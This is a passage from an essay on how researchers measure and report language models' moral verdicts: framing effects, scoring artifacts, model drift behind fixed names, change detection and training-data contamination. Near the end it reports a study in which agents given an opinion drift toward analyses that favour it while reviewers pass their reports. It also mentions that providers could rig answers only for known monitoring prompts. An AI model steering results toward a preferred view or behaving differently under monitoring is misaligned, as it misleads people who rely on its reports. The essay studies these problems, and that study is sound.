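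Gringras also did not report the planned permutations, and states that the counts of significant specifications are not a separate test of the curve. A joint test was possible because the models answered the same questions with and without a scaffold, so researchers could have swapped the scaffold and no-scaffold labels within each question. The test would hardly have mattered for map-reduce, whose overall loss was far too large to be due to chance. The other two scaffolds each lowered the overall score by only 0.8 points, and their losses were significant in 15 and 12 of the 18 specifications. Those counts are hard to interpret without a joint test, because all 18 specifications reuse largely the same answers.

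## What a spread of verdicts shows

When a model's share of "permissible" verdicts is 9% under one framing and 99% under another, at least four explanations are possible. The model may have no view on the question. It may have a stable view that each framing measures with some error. It may be responding correctly to moral differences between the framings. Or the spread may reflect the difficulty of the question. All four apply only if the verdicts really differ, so researchers should check this first.

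### Spread that comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring creates much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers report. They gave seven models six sets of questions with known answers and phrased the instructions in 12 ways. When software scored Google's Gemma-2 by comparing the probabilities it gave to the listed options, its score on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another model judged whether Gemma-2's written replies meant the same as the correct answer.

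But stable averages can hide changes on single questions. People checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each of several sets. For 86% of the science questions above, Gemma-2 was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. The figure was 52% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set, so wording still mattered on hard questions even with careful scoring.

Scoring probably also inflates the best-known figure in *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, August 2026), a study of moral self-consistency that reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The study used four scenarios, including one about a dying woman with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Each scenario had three prompts that stressed duties, three that stressed outcomes and three that stressed character. Each of three small open models answered all 36 prompts once. People and Gemini-based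 software then translated the replies into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary, possible or obligatory, and looked for conflicts between replies to prompts of the same kind.

The 78% is 7 of 9 pairs of replies, all about the woman with dementia and all from prompts about duty. Over the whole study, the published rates for each scenario add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18%. Even 18% may be too high. One prompt asks whether it is right to lie to the woman and another whether it is right to tell her the truth, so a consistent model should often answer them differently. In a worked example, one reply said that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and her co-authors treated these as inconsistent, but most readers would see a difference of emphasis.

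### Uncertainty and inconsistency

Once the scoring is sound, researchers can separate two kinds of variation that an average combines. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues did this for 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Their survey, MoralChoice, had 687 scenarios with one clearly better action and 680 without. They put each scenario in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the options, and sampled five or ten replies to each form.

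They measured uncertainty with entropy, which, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, runs from 0 for unanimous verdicts to 1 for an even split. For a share p of one verdict out of two, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the average share has two parts:

H(average share) = average of H(share) within each form + divergence between forms

The first part is uncertainty and the second is inconsistency. If a model splits evenly under all six forms, its average share has an entropy of 1, all of it uncertainty. The average share also has an entropy of 1 if a model always answers "permissible" under three forms and never under the other three, but then all of it is inconsistency. In the invented study with 24 framings, uncertainty would be 0.74 and inconsistency 0.25.

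Most models in the survey chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some small OpenAI models of the time were confident under each question form but gave conflicting answers across forms, even in clear cases. The results depend partly on the researchers' choices. Scherrer and colleagues point out that the analyst must decide how much weight to give each form, because it is hard to know how users would phrase a question. They also recorded a share of 50% whenever a model gave no valid answer to a form, which makes a refusal look like uncertainty.

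### No view to report

Someone has a view on a question only if they tend to give the same answer when it is asked in equivalent ways. If a model favours one act when the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" but the opposite act when they are labelled "(A)" and "(B)", its behaviour gives no reason to call either answer its view. Oh and Demberg concluded from results like these that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

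*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models rank wrongs consistently, as any judge who weighs moral values should. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A should also be worse than C. Five models read pairs of short descriptions of acts and chose the morally worse act in each pair. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers used six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer as its first token, rather than sampling replies.

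| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | In every pair, the model gives the higher-ranked wrong at least 50% | 36 |
| One ranking, held firmly | In every pair, it gives the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% | 8 |
| A mix of rankings | The model could be drawing one of several rankings at random for each choice | 13 |

The third standard would suit a model whose verdicts come from a mix of moral outlooks, but it still rules out many patterns. To meet it, a model that always judges A worse than B and B worse than C must also always judge A worse than C, because every ranking in the mix puts them in that order. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the places where the verdicts failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

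The main objection to the "no view" reading is that the answers are far from random. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking with probability 7! / 2²¹, or 0.24%. The models produced one in 60% of sets, and GPT-5.2 did in 10 of 12. Some of that structure may have nothing to do with morality. If the pairs followed one fixed list of principles, a model that always chose the first description would produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the order would reverse it. One of Grok's rankings did almost reverse. But position alone can't explain why physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 consistent rankings. The models also had to answer without reasoning, so the study can't show what they would conclude with it.

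Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which people's moral judgments also changed with order and wording, and consider it unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. It is reasonable to say that a person or a model has no settled view on questions where trivial changes reverse the answer, but few would infer from such experiments that people have no moral views.

### A stable view measured with noise

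On the second reading, each framing pushes the verdict share away from the model's real position:

share under framing f = v + e_f

Here v is the position and e_f is the shift caused by framing f. If the shifts cancel, the average over many framings recovers v, much as an exam with many questions measures ability better than a single question.

Wasson and colleagues' results seem at first to be good evidence for this. When they averaged each pair over the 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. Violations of physical care ranked first and violations of loyalty last, as they did for most people in an earlier experiment.

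The researchers draw the opposite conclusion. The average rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets, and Gemini's averages fitted a mix of rankings although none of its 12 sets did. They call this an "aggregation artifact", a structure that averaging creates. The mismatch alone doesn't prove their point, because seven principles have 5,040 possible orders, and 12 noisy measurements of one true ranking could each be wrong in some detail while their average was right. However, human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level. The models may therefore have agreed about how bad the described acts were without ranking the principles behind them.

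A more serious objection is that the pushes need not cancel. If every framing shares a push b, the average approaches v + b, and adding framings makes the estimate more precise without removing b. The researcher's choice of framings determines b. In the invented example, the average is 79% for one wording and 29% for the other, and nothing in the data shows that the midpoint is the model's position.

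### A response to moral differences

A model's verdict should sometimes change between versions of a question. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier test in which models seemed oversensitive to the wording of moral scenarios. Some of the test's rewordings had changed the meaning or made little sense, as in "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". A model that rated this version the same as the original would have ignored the difference between them. Similarly, a model can call an act permissible and advise against it without contradicting itself.

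A model's sensitivity to moral differences between framings cannot explain why its verdicts change with the order or labels of the options. This explanation is also too easy to defend, because someone determined to see good judgment in a model can nearly always find a moral difference between two framings after seeing the verdicts. It is credible only if researchers said beforehand which differences should change the verdict, and in which direction.

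### A hard question

There is good evidence that verdicts vary most on difficult questions. The models in the MoralChoice survey were mostly uncertain in ambiguous cases, and the verdict flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found were concentrated in dilemmas where identical runs already gave different verdicts. Lee and colleagues found that models were more biased towards inaction on dilemmas where the simulated adherents of rival ethical theories disagreed more.

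One would expect a careful judge to be unsure about a hard question under every framing, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why a model answers "permissible" in 95% of runs under one framing and 5% under an equivalent one. When a model has no strong leaning, a small push can settle the answer, as Huang's equation shows. Difficulty then explains why the answer is easy to change, but the change still comes from the framing.

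The spread of a model's verdicts is also a poor measure of how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans and had four models rate each scenario 500 times. The spread of the models' ratings was among the measures that matched the spread of human opinion worst. The models generally did better when the researchers asked them directly how people's answers would vary. The researchers used only one wording of each scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether spread across framings matches human disagreement any better.

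### Telling the four readings apart

Each reading makes predictions that researchers can test with more runs.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No view | Earlier verdicts don't help to predict verdicts on new framings or related questions | The average of half the framings predicts the other half |
| Stable view with noise | Different families of framings give similar averages | The averages stay apart however many framings each family has |
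| Moral differences | Changes that matter morally move the verdict in the expected direction, and order and labels don't | Swapping the labels moves the verdict as much as changing the stakes |
| Hard question | Shares stay near 50% within each framing, and the spread shrinks when a new fact makes the case easy | The model gives confident, opposite verdicts under equivalent framings |

To test the first two readings, researchers could take 50 dilemmas, average each dilemma's verdicts over half of the framings and check how well these averages predict the averages over the other half. They should keep similar framings in the same half, because wording shared between the halves could make them agree. If the averages predict well, something about the model is stable, though it may be a bias such as a reaction to the word "kill".

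To test the last reading, that the verdicts vary because the question is hard, researchers could add a fact that nearly everyone would find decisive. For example, if the terminally ill patient has withdrawn the request to die, whether the doctor may go ahead is no longer a hard question. If the verdict still changes with the framing, difficulty was not the explanation.

The same curve can have more than one explanation. A model may be unsure about assisted dying, tend to answer yes, and also respond sensibly to a detail about the patient's family. Researchers should then report how much of the spread each specification choice accounts for, rather than attributing all of it to one explanation.

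### From a stable verdict to a right one

A narrow spread invites a different mistake. If a model says "impermissible" under every framing, it is tempting to conclude that the act really is impermissible. That inference has five steps:

1. The model gave the same verdict under every framing tested.
2. It would therefore give that verdict under nearly all framings of the question.
3. The verdict therefore depends on what the question is about and not on how someone words it.
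4. The model therefore reached the verdict by weighing the moral considerations in the case.
5. A verdict that a model reaches in this way, and repeats under every framing, is probably right.

The second step is sound if the researchers drew the framings at random from a broad generator. The third step fails if all the framings share a feature that nobody thought to vary. The fourth fails if the subject alone triggers the verdict, for example because the model learned in training to discourage anything involving suicide. The fifth fails because every framing goes through the same trained model. If that model learned a mistaken moral assumption in training, it will repeat the mistake each time, even when it weighs the case carefully.

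Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) documented shared biases of this kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, earlier titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). Their abstract describes four studies. In the first, with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The second, with 474 people, found the same and also showed that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question reversed their advice. The third, with 491 people, found both biases in the models again, using everyday dilemmas from Reddit. According to PsyPost, the human participants in that study showed neither. The fourth compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and pointed to that training as the likely source of the biases.

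Pairing a question with its opposite reveals a bias towards answering "no", as it did in Huang's tests. A bias towards inaction is harder to detect because both questions are about the same act. In all 24 framings about assisted dying, the doctor's alternative is to do nothing, so a model biased towards inaction could give a verdict against the act every time.

Lee and colleagues' paired dilemmas, such as the one about the injured deer, can expose this lean because doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions. GPT-4o-mini answered "no", meaning inaction, to both versions in 45% of dilemmas. Across the eight models, this rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B, and it was lower for the larger model in each of three families. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, choosing to act in both versions 23% of the time.

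Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could defend some of the double "no" answers. But when the researchers asked models to state a moral principle before deciding, the average rate of double "no" answers fell and more verdicts favoured the same outcome in both versions. So at least some of the original answers did not follow from the principles the models would state.

Models can also give stable verdicts that contradict each other. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements drawn from utilitarian ethics. It used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and ran each version ten times. In 25 of 30 measurements, the answers varied little enough to count as consistent, by a threshold the researchers set by eye. On statements about helping everyone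 impartially, even at a cost to oneself, Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 5.82 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.15. Both models counted as consistent on these statements, but if the statements have a correct rating, at least one of them is wrong.

### Why a majority of framings is not a vote

If 20 of 24 framings yield "impermissible", it may be misleading to treat the result as a 20-to-4 vote. People count votes partly because each voter has a claim to be heard, which a wording does not have. Another reason is that many independent judges can be more reliable than one. If 25 independent judges each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

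A model's verdicts under different framings are not independent. Suppose ten framings all yield "impermissible". If the verdicts were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, this unanimity would be (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, times as likely if "impermissible" were right as if it were wrong. But if training has already fixed the model's verdict, the ten framings will agree whether the verdict is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence either way.

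Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence only to the extent that their training differs. In the MoralChoice survey, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely on ambiguous scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child for help to die. Each of the four models chose refusal at least 75% of the time, on average across the six question forms. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the four agree because their developers trained them to match human preferences. If so, the agreement may reflect what the people who rated the training examples preferred, or what the companies considered safe.

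### What a report may say

The wording of a conclusion should match the pattern of the verdicts. In a robust result, the model's usual verdict is the same under nearly every framing. In a split result, the framings fall into groups with opposite verdicts, and one identifiable choice separates the groups. In a fragile result, trivial changes reverse the verdict with no clear pattern. The examples below are invented.

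| Result | A conclusion the evidence supports | A conclusion it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | "In March, model A answered 'permissible' in at least 85% of runs under each of our 24 framings." | "An impartial analysis finds assisted dying permissible." |
| Split | "Model A usually approved of the act when we asked whether it was permissible, and usually condemned it when we asked whether it was wrong." | "Model A is 54% in favour of assisted dying." |
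| Fragile | "Model A gave no stable verdict. Its answer changed with the order and labels of the options." | "Model A leans slightly towards permitting assisted dying." |

When the verdicts split into two groups, researchers should also report whether the choice that separates the groups matters morally. If one group of framings mentions pressure from relatives and the other doesn't, the model has given different verdicts on different cases, and researchers can report both. If the groups differ only in how the question is asked, there is no more reason to treat one verdict as the model's own than the other.

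A model may also answer "permissible" in about half of its runs under every framing. The report can then describe this near-even division as stable across framings. The boundaries between these results are a matter of judgment. A researcher who sets them after seeing the curve can relabel a split result as robust, so the plan should state them in advance.

### Verdicts as evidence of what reflection would conclude

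People who hope that models' reasoning could help settle what AI should serve need some reason to think that careful reflection would lead to the same verdict as the model's. A fragile verdict gives them almost no reason to think so, but a split verdict can be useful if it draws attention to a distinction, such as the one between permissible and advisable actions, that people then find important on its merits.

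A robust verdict may reflect only the model's training. As 404 Media reports, Cheung and her co-authors warn that the intuitions of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". Removing known biases doesn't solve this. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that someone has to decide which biases to correct. It suggests judging a bias by how well it performs in the world, but contested moral questions have no agreed measure of performance.

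Human reflection arguably has the same weakness, because everyone reasons with the assumptions of their own upbringing, but people with different upbringings can challenge each other and examine an argument without trusting whoever made it. Models could take part in this. A model's verdict would be better evidence if it survived the strongest arguments on each side, models with very different training also reached it, and critics could find no fault in the reasons given.

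Telling a model to reflect may not help. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce the bias towards inaction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a moral principle first, reduced it on average but also made models more likely to choose action in both versions. Asking the model to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed case, made the bias worse on average, although both are standard advice for people who want to think fairly.

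## Closed models that change

Any conclusion about a model's verdicts rests on the assumption that one model gave all the answers. Researchers can't check this with a closed model, which runs only on servers its provider controls. On 5 March 2026, Himmelreich asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the original trolley question 1,000 times, and 30.3% of the replies were "yes". Nine days later, with the same snapshot, prompt and settings, 14% of 100 replies were "yes".

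### What can change under a fixed name

The damage depends on when the model changes. Suppose researchers register a plan in January, run their framings in March and publish in June. If the model changes in February, the registered plan no longer describes the system they test, although they can still compare framings with one another. If it changes halfway through the run, the comparison between framings is also compromised, because some framings went to the old system and others to the new one. If it changes in July, the results still describe the model as it was in March, but nobody can repeat them.

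| What changes | Can an outsider detect it? | Does it break a preregistration? | Does it break a multiverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | Often, from a changelog or from tests of the output | Yes, unless the plan names a snapshot | Yes, if it happens during the run |
| Safety filter | Only with prompts that the filter reacts to | Yes, even if the plan names a snapshot | Yes, if it happens during the run, and perhaps for some framings only |
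| Hidden system prompt | Often, but not what the new prompt contains | Yes | Yes, if it happens during the run |
| Hardware, batching or number format | Sometimes, but it can look the same as new weights | Only if the shift is lasting | Only if the shift is lasting and happens during the run |
| Retirement | Yes | Yes, if it comes before the run | It prevents missing framings and reruns |

An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently recommends. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine model developers they examined, only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias stands for. Researchers can avoid a model changing under the same name by specifying a snapshot, but not if they study a chatbot. None of the seven developers that run one discloses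 which snapshot the chatbot uses.

Safety filters can differ between providers as well as over time. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's service does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on each.

A hidden system prompt is part of every framing, so changing it changes all the framings at once. The version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving such changes in 2025. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

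Ordinary batching noise varies from request to request and mostly averages out over hundreds of runs. A provider can also cause a lasting shift, for example by storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save money, and faults can have similar effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

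### How outsiders look for changes

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They flagged a change when the averages over 24 requests differed from those over the previous 24 by much more than usual.

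They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but many people use through hosting companies. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the GPT-4o snapshot that Himmelreich later tested. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

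That method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supplied. The 2026 method needs only the replies. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so at temperature 0 the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

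Researchers who choose temperature 0 for repeatability make verdicts more vulnerable to small updates when the model is almost evenly divided on a moral question. Suppose the score for "permissible" is 0.1 higher than the score for "impermissible", and an update makes it 0.1 lower. The share of "permissible" verdicts falls from 52% to 48% at temperature 1, but from 100% to zero at temperature 0.

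Neither method identifies what changed. Both can also miss a new safety filter, because a filter triggered by talk of killing people is unlikely to affect a reply to the letter "x".

### The nine-day shift

Himmelreich's result is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two shares is 16.3 percentage points, more than four times its standard error of 3.8 points.

| Reply to the original trolley prompt | 5 March (1,000 runs) | 14 March (100 runs) |
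|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30.3% | 14% |
| No | 20.7% | 17% |
| No clear answer | 35.3% | 48% |
| Refusal | 13.7% | 21% |

GPT-4o gave a clear answer in 31% of runs, down from 51%, rather than switching from "yes" to "no". Among the clear answers, the share of "yes" fell from 59% to 45%, but only 31 replies on 14 March were clear, so that drop could be due to chance.

Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model's weights, but does not rule out other changes in how it serves the model. There is some support for this. The service reported the same snapshot on both dates, and the rates were stable within each session. Pfeffer and colleagues, using the same snapshot and prompt in the second half of 2024, had recorded only 1.7% refusals, so refusals rose at each measurement. (The two studies' sorting rules may not match exactly.)

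However, a filter that blocks replies should mainly produce refusals, and the largest increase was in unclear answers, which GPT-4o presumably wrote itself. A new hidden instruction could explain that increase at least as well as a filter could. OpenAI may also have changed nothing between the two dates, if it was running two configurations all along and each session reached a different one.

OpenAI's system fingerprint could have narrowed this down. It is a short code returned with a reply, and Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says it represents the backend configuration the model runs with. OpenAI told developers in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) that if the code differs, outputs may differ because of changes to its systems. Himmelreich did not record the fingerprint, and now recommends that researchers log it for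 every reply.

Different codes on 5 and 14 March would have shown that the two sessions used different configurations, but not that the configuration caused the shift. Identical codes would have been evidence against a backend change, though not conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the code covers safety filters. Two codes within one session would have been the most informative outcome, because Himmelreich could then have compared the replies under each code on the same day, with the same software and prompt.

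*AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo returned two different fingerprint codes. Researchers need to log how often each code appears, because a single unfamiliar code may not mean that anything has changed.

### Stability over months and over hours

In 2023 a team of political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play respondents to a US election survey and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran the same prompt in April, June and July. A line predicting the June ratings from the April ones had a slope of 0.93, where 1 would mean no systematic change, and the difference from 1 was within the range of random variation. By July the coldest ratings had risen, and the warmest had fallen by less.

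The likely cause is OpenAI's upgrade of the default version on 25 June, though the team could not tell what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI had promised to keep the original version available until September, so researchers could have temporarily avoided the upgrade by naming that version. Himmelreich named a specific version of GPT-4o and still found a shift.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026). They asked six chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short vignettes. Each chatbot rated the whole set five times, in a different order each time.

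Their main measure of stability, the intraclass correlation, is the proportion of the variation in single ratings that comes from lasting differences between vignettes. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. They also report Cronbach's alpha, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The higher figures add little, because alpha describes the reliability of an average over all five rounds. If r is the intraclass correlation, then

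α = 5r / (1 + 4r)

and an r of 0.77 gives an alpha of 0.94. The overall figures also conceal weak spots. For vignettes about loyalty, Gemini's intraclass correlation was only 0.05.

All five rounds took place within five hours. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley question were also stable within each of Himmelreich's sessions, so it might well have passed a five-hour test on either date. The five-round study found that most of these chatbots rated the vignettes fairly consistently over those hours, but it didn't test whether they would give the same ratings a week later.

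### What providers promise

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID stay fixed for as long as the ID exists. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, an ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date but still refers to a single snapshot. The older claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated ID, so a plan that uses that model should give the dated ID.

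The promise does not cover everything that can affect a verdict. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Outsiders also have to trust that the promise is kept. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets the public verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests.

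Providers do publish retirement dates.

| Model | Date of notice | Shutdown | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) and GPT-4o mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page. A registered report could easily spend longer than that in peer review, so the plan should name a replacement model.

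After 14 January, researchers will be unable to repeat the nine-day comparison through OpenAI's standard service, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of those they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again, which would let researchers test them with framings that earlier studies left out.

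A company can also remove a model from its chatbot long before developers lose access to it. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about three weeks before Himmelreich's first measurement. By then, GPT-4o's verdicts were no longer evidence of the advice ChatGPT's users were getting.

### Controlling for drift

Interleaving the framings by sending requests in random order keeps drift from looking like a framing effect. Suppose two wordings have the same effect, but the share of "yes" answers falls overnight from 30% to 14%. Running one wording each day would show a false difference of 16 points, whereas splitting each wording evenly across both days would give both an average of 22%. Himmelreich ran the four main wordings on the same day, so the nine-day shift can't explain why GPT-4o's rate varied so much among them.

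Interleaving the requests gives an average share of 22%, which is not the share on either day. It also can't prevent a new filter from creating a difference between the framings if the filter reacts to only one of them. Researchers can spot this by plotting each framing's share against time.

A second option is to treat the date as a dimension of the multiverse and run the whole grid on several dates. If the true share varies from date to date with standard deviation τ, the standard error of the average over D dates and N runs in total is roughly

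SE = √(τ² / D + p(1 − p) / N)

Suppose p is 30%, τ is 10 percentage points and N is 1,000.

| Dates | Runs on each date | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 4 | 250 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |

Without drift, the standard error would be 1.4 points in every row. A researcher who collects all the data on one date and ignores drift would therefore report a margin of error about seven times too small.

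The formula assumes that the share fluctuates around a stable level. If the provider has permanently replaced a filter, the average combines results from two systems, and researchers should report the periods separately. A campaigner could also rerun one prompt every week and publish only the most favourable week's result, so the plan has to fix the dates in advance.

Repeating a fixed panel, a small set of questions that never changes, can reveal drift between full studies. The panel should include some questions likely to trigger a safety filter and some that are not. If answers change only on the first kind, a filter is the more likely cause. But with 100 runs per question each time, the share of runs giving a particular verdict has to move by about 13 percentage points from a starting value near 30% to be distinguishable from chance. Testing many questions also produces false alarms,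 since comparing twenty questions every week for a year takes 1,040 tests, and about 52 would be significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed.

A provider's terms of service may also discourage panels. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses on competing products that could cover it.

Researchers could also give each verdict an expiry date. The verdict might lapse when the provider retires the snapshot, or after three months unless a new panel run produces the same verdict. At the average rate of 0.86 suspected changes a year, an endpoint has a 19% chance of changing within three months and a 58% chance within a year. The rate varied widely between providers, so no single period suits them all. Three months would have been far too long for Himmelreich's result of 5 March. An expiry date also doesn't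 help people who see the verdict quoted without it.

Archiving the raw replies, with their times, settings and fingerprints, preserves the model's output even if the provider later withdraws the model. But an archive can't show how the model would have responded to other framings, or prove that the replies are genuine or complete.

Open-weight models solve more of the problem. Researchers can download the weights and publish a hash (a short code calculated from the files) so that anyone can confirm years later that they have the same model. They should run the files themselves or use a host that identifies each deployment by its hash. Abraham and Bucknall found only one such host, Replicate, among the seven they examined. Even with identical files, different chips can produce slightly different probabilities. Large models also need expensive hardware.

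Results from an open model don't show how a closed one behaves. If the campaigner claims that ChatGPT considers assisted dying permissible, even a perfectly repeatable result from Llama is evidence only about Llama. An open model can still serve as a control. If Himmelreich had sent the same prompts to an unchanged open model on both dates with the same software, a steady result would have made a software fault less likely.

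### When published framings become training data

Publishing the framings also complicates comparisons over time, because developers collect training text from the web. A later model may learn from the prompts, the published verdicts and the criticism of models that answered inconsistently. A developer may also deliberately train on the framings to avoid the embarrassment of an inconsistent model.

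Suppose a model's share of "permissible" verdicts ranges from 9% to 99% across 24 published framings. Its successor, whose training data included those framings, ranges only from 80% to 90% on them. If the successor's share still ranges from 9% to 99% on new framings of the same question, the apparent gain in stability shows only that it learned how to answer the published 24. A snapshot whose weights are really fixed cannot learn from framings published after its training, so the risk arises when researchers compare successive models or use an alias. The next-model protocol carries the same risk if researchers publish their prompts long before the next release.

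Well-known dilemmas already have this problem. Himmelreich described the trolley case in full without naming it, partly because a model may have memorised answers to questions that use the name. But a model can still recognise such a famous story from the description.

Providers could also make a changing model look stable without any training. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise the prompts that monitors use and keep its answers constant only for those. They think being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Abraham and Bucknall raise a related concern that providers may optimise for a fixed test while behaviour drifts elsewhere.

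Training can produce real stability. A model that has learned to ignore the order of the options, even on dilemmas it has never seen, has become more consistent. But the improvement may be narrow, as it was for the small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained, which remained almost as sycophantic as before.

Researchers can test for this by publishing half of their framings and keeping a comparable half private. If a later model gives consistent verdicts on the published half but erratic ones on the private half, its apparent stability probably comes from exposure to the published prompts. Testing a closed model sends the private framings to the provider's servers, so researchers need new framings for each round. They also have to publish the used ones afterwards so that readers can judge whether both halves express the same question.

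## Automated search, disclosure rules and enforcement

People take a long time to write new framings for every test, but an AI agent, a language model that can run software and act on the results, can do it in minutes. At $2.50 per thousand calls, the rate in the 600,000-call example, an agent can run 1,000 framings of one dilemma 20 times each for $50. Someone can then publish all 1,000 to show how the model answers, or, if they want the verdict "permissible", keep only the framing that most favors that verdict and delete the rest.

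### Agents with opinions

Most of the evidence on how agents search comes from data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents data from an international survey and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The system prompt stated a pro-immigration view for half the agents and an anti-immigration view for the other half. All the agents were instructed to analyse the data rigorously, without any instruction to favour a result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

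In the first round, the two groups' results were nearly identical. They diverged as the agents explored different analyses. The pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by the number of new arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates, and less often by the number of immigrants already in the country, which tended to give negative ones. The gap widened again when the agents chose which result to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap appeared even when the immigration figures were shuffled to remove any real effect.

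The finished reports gave little sign of this. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports, and passed reports from opposing sides at similar rates. Most of the human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 reports they checked. All reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication.

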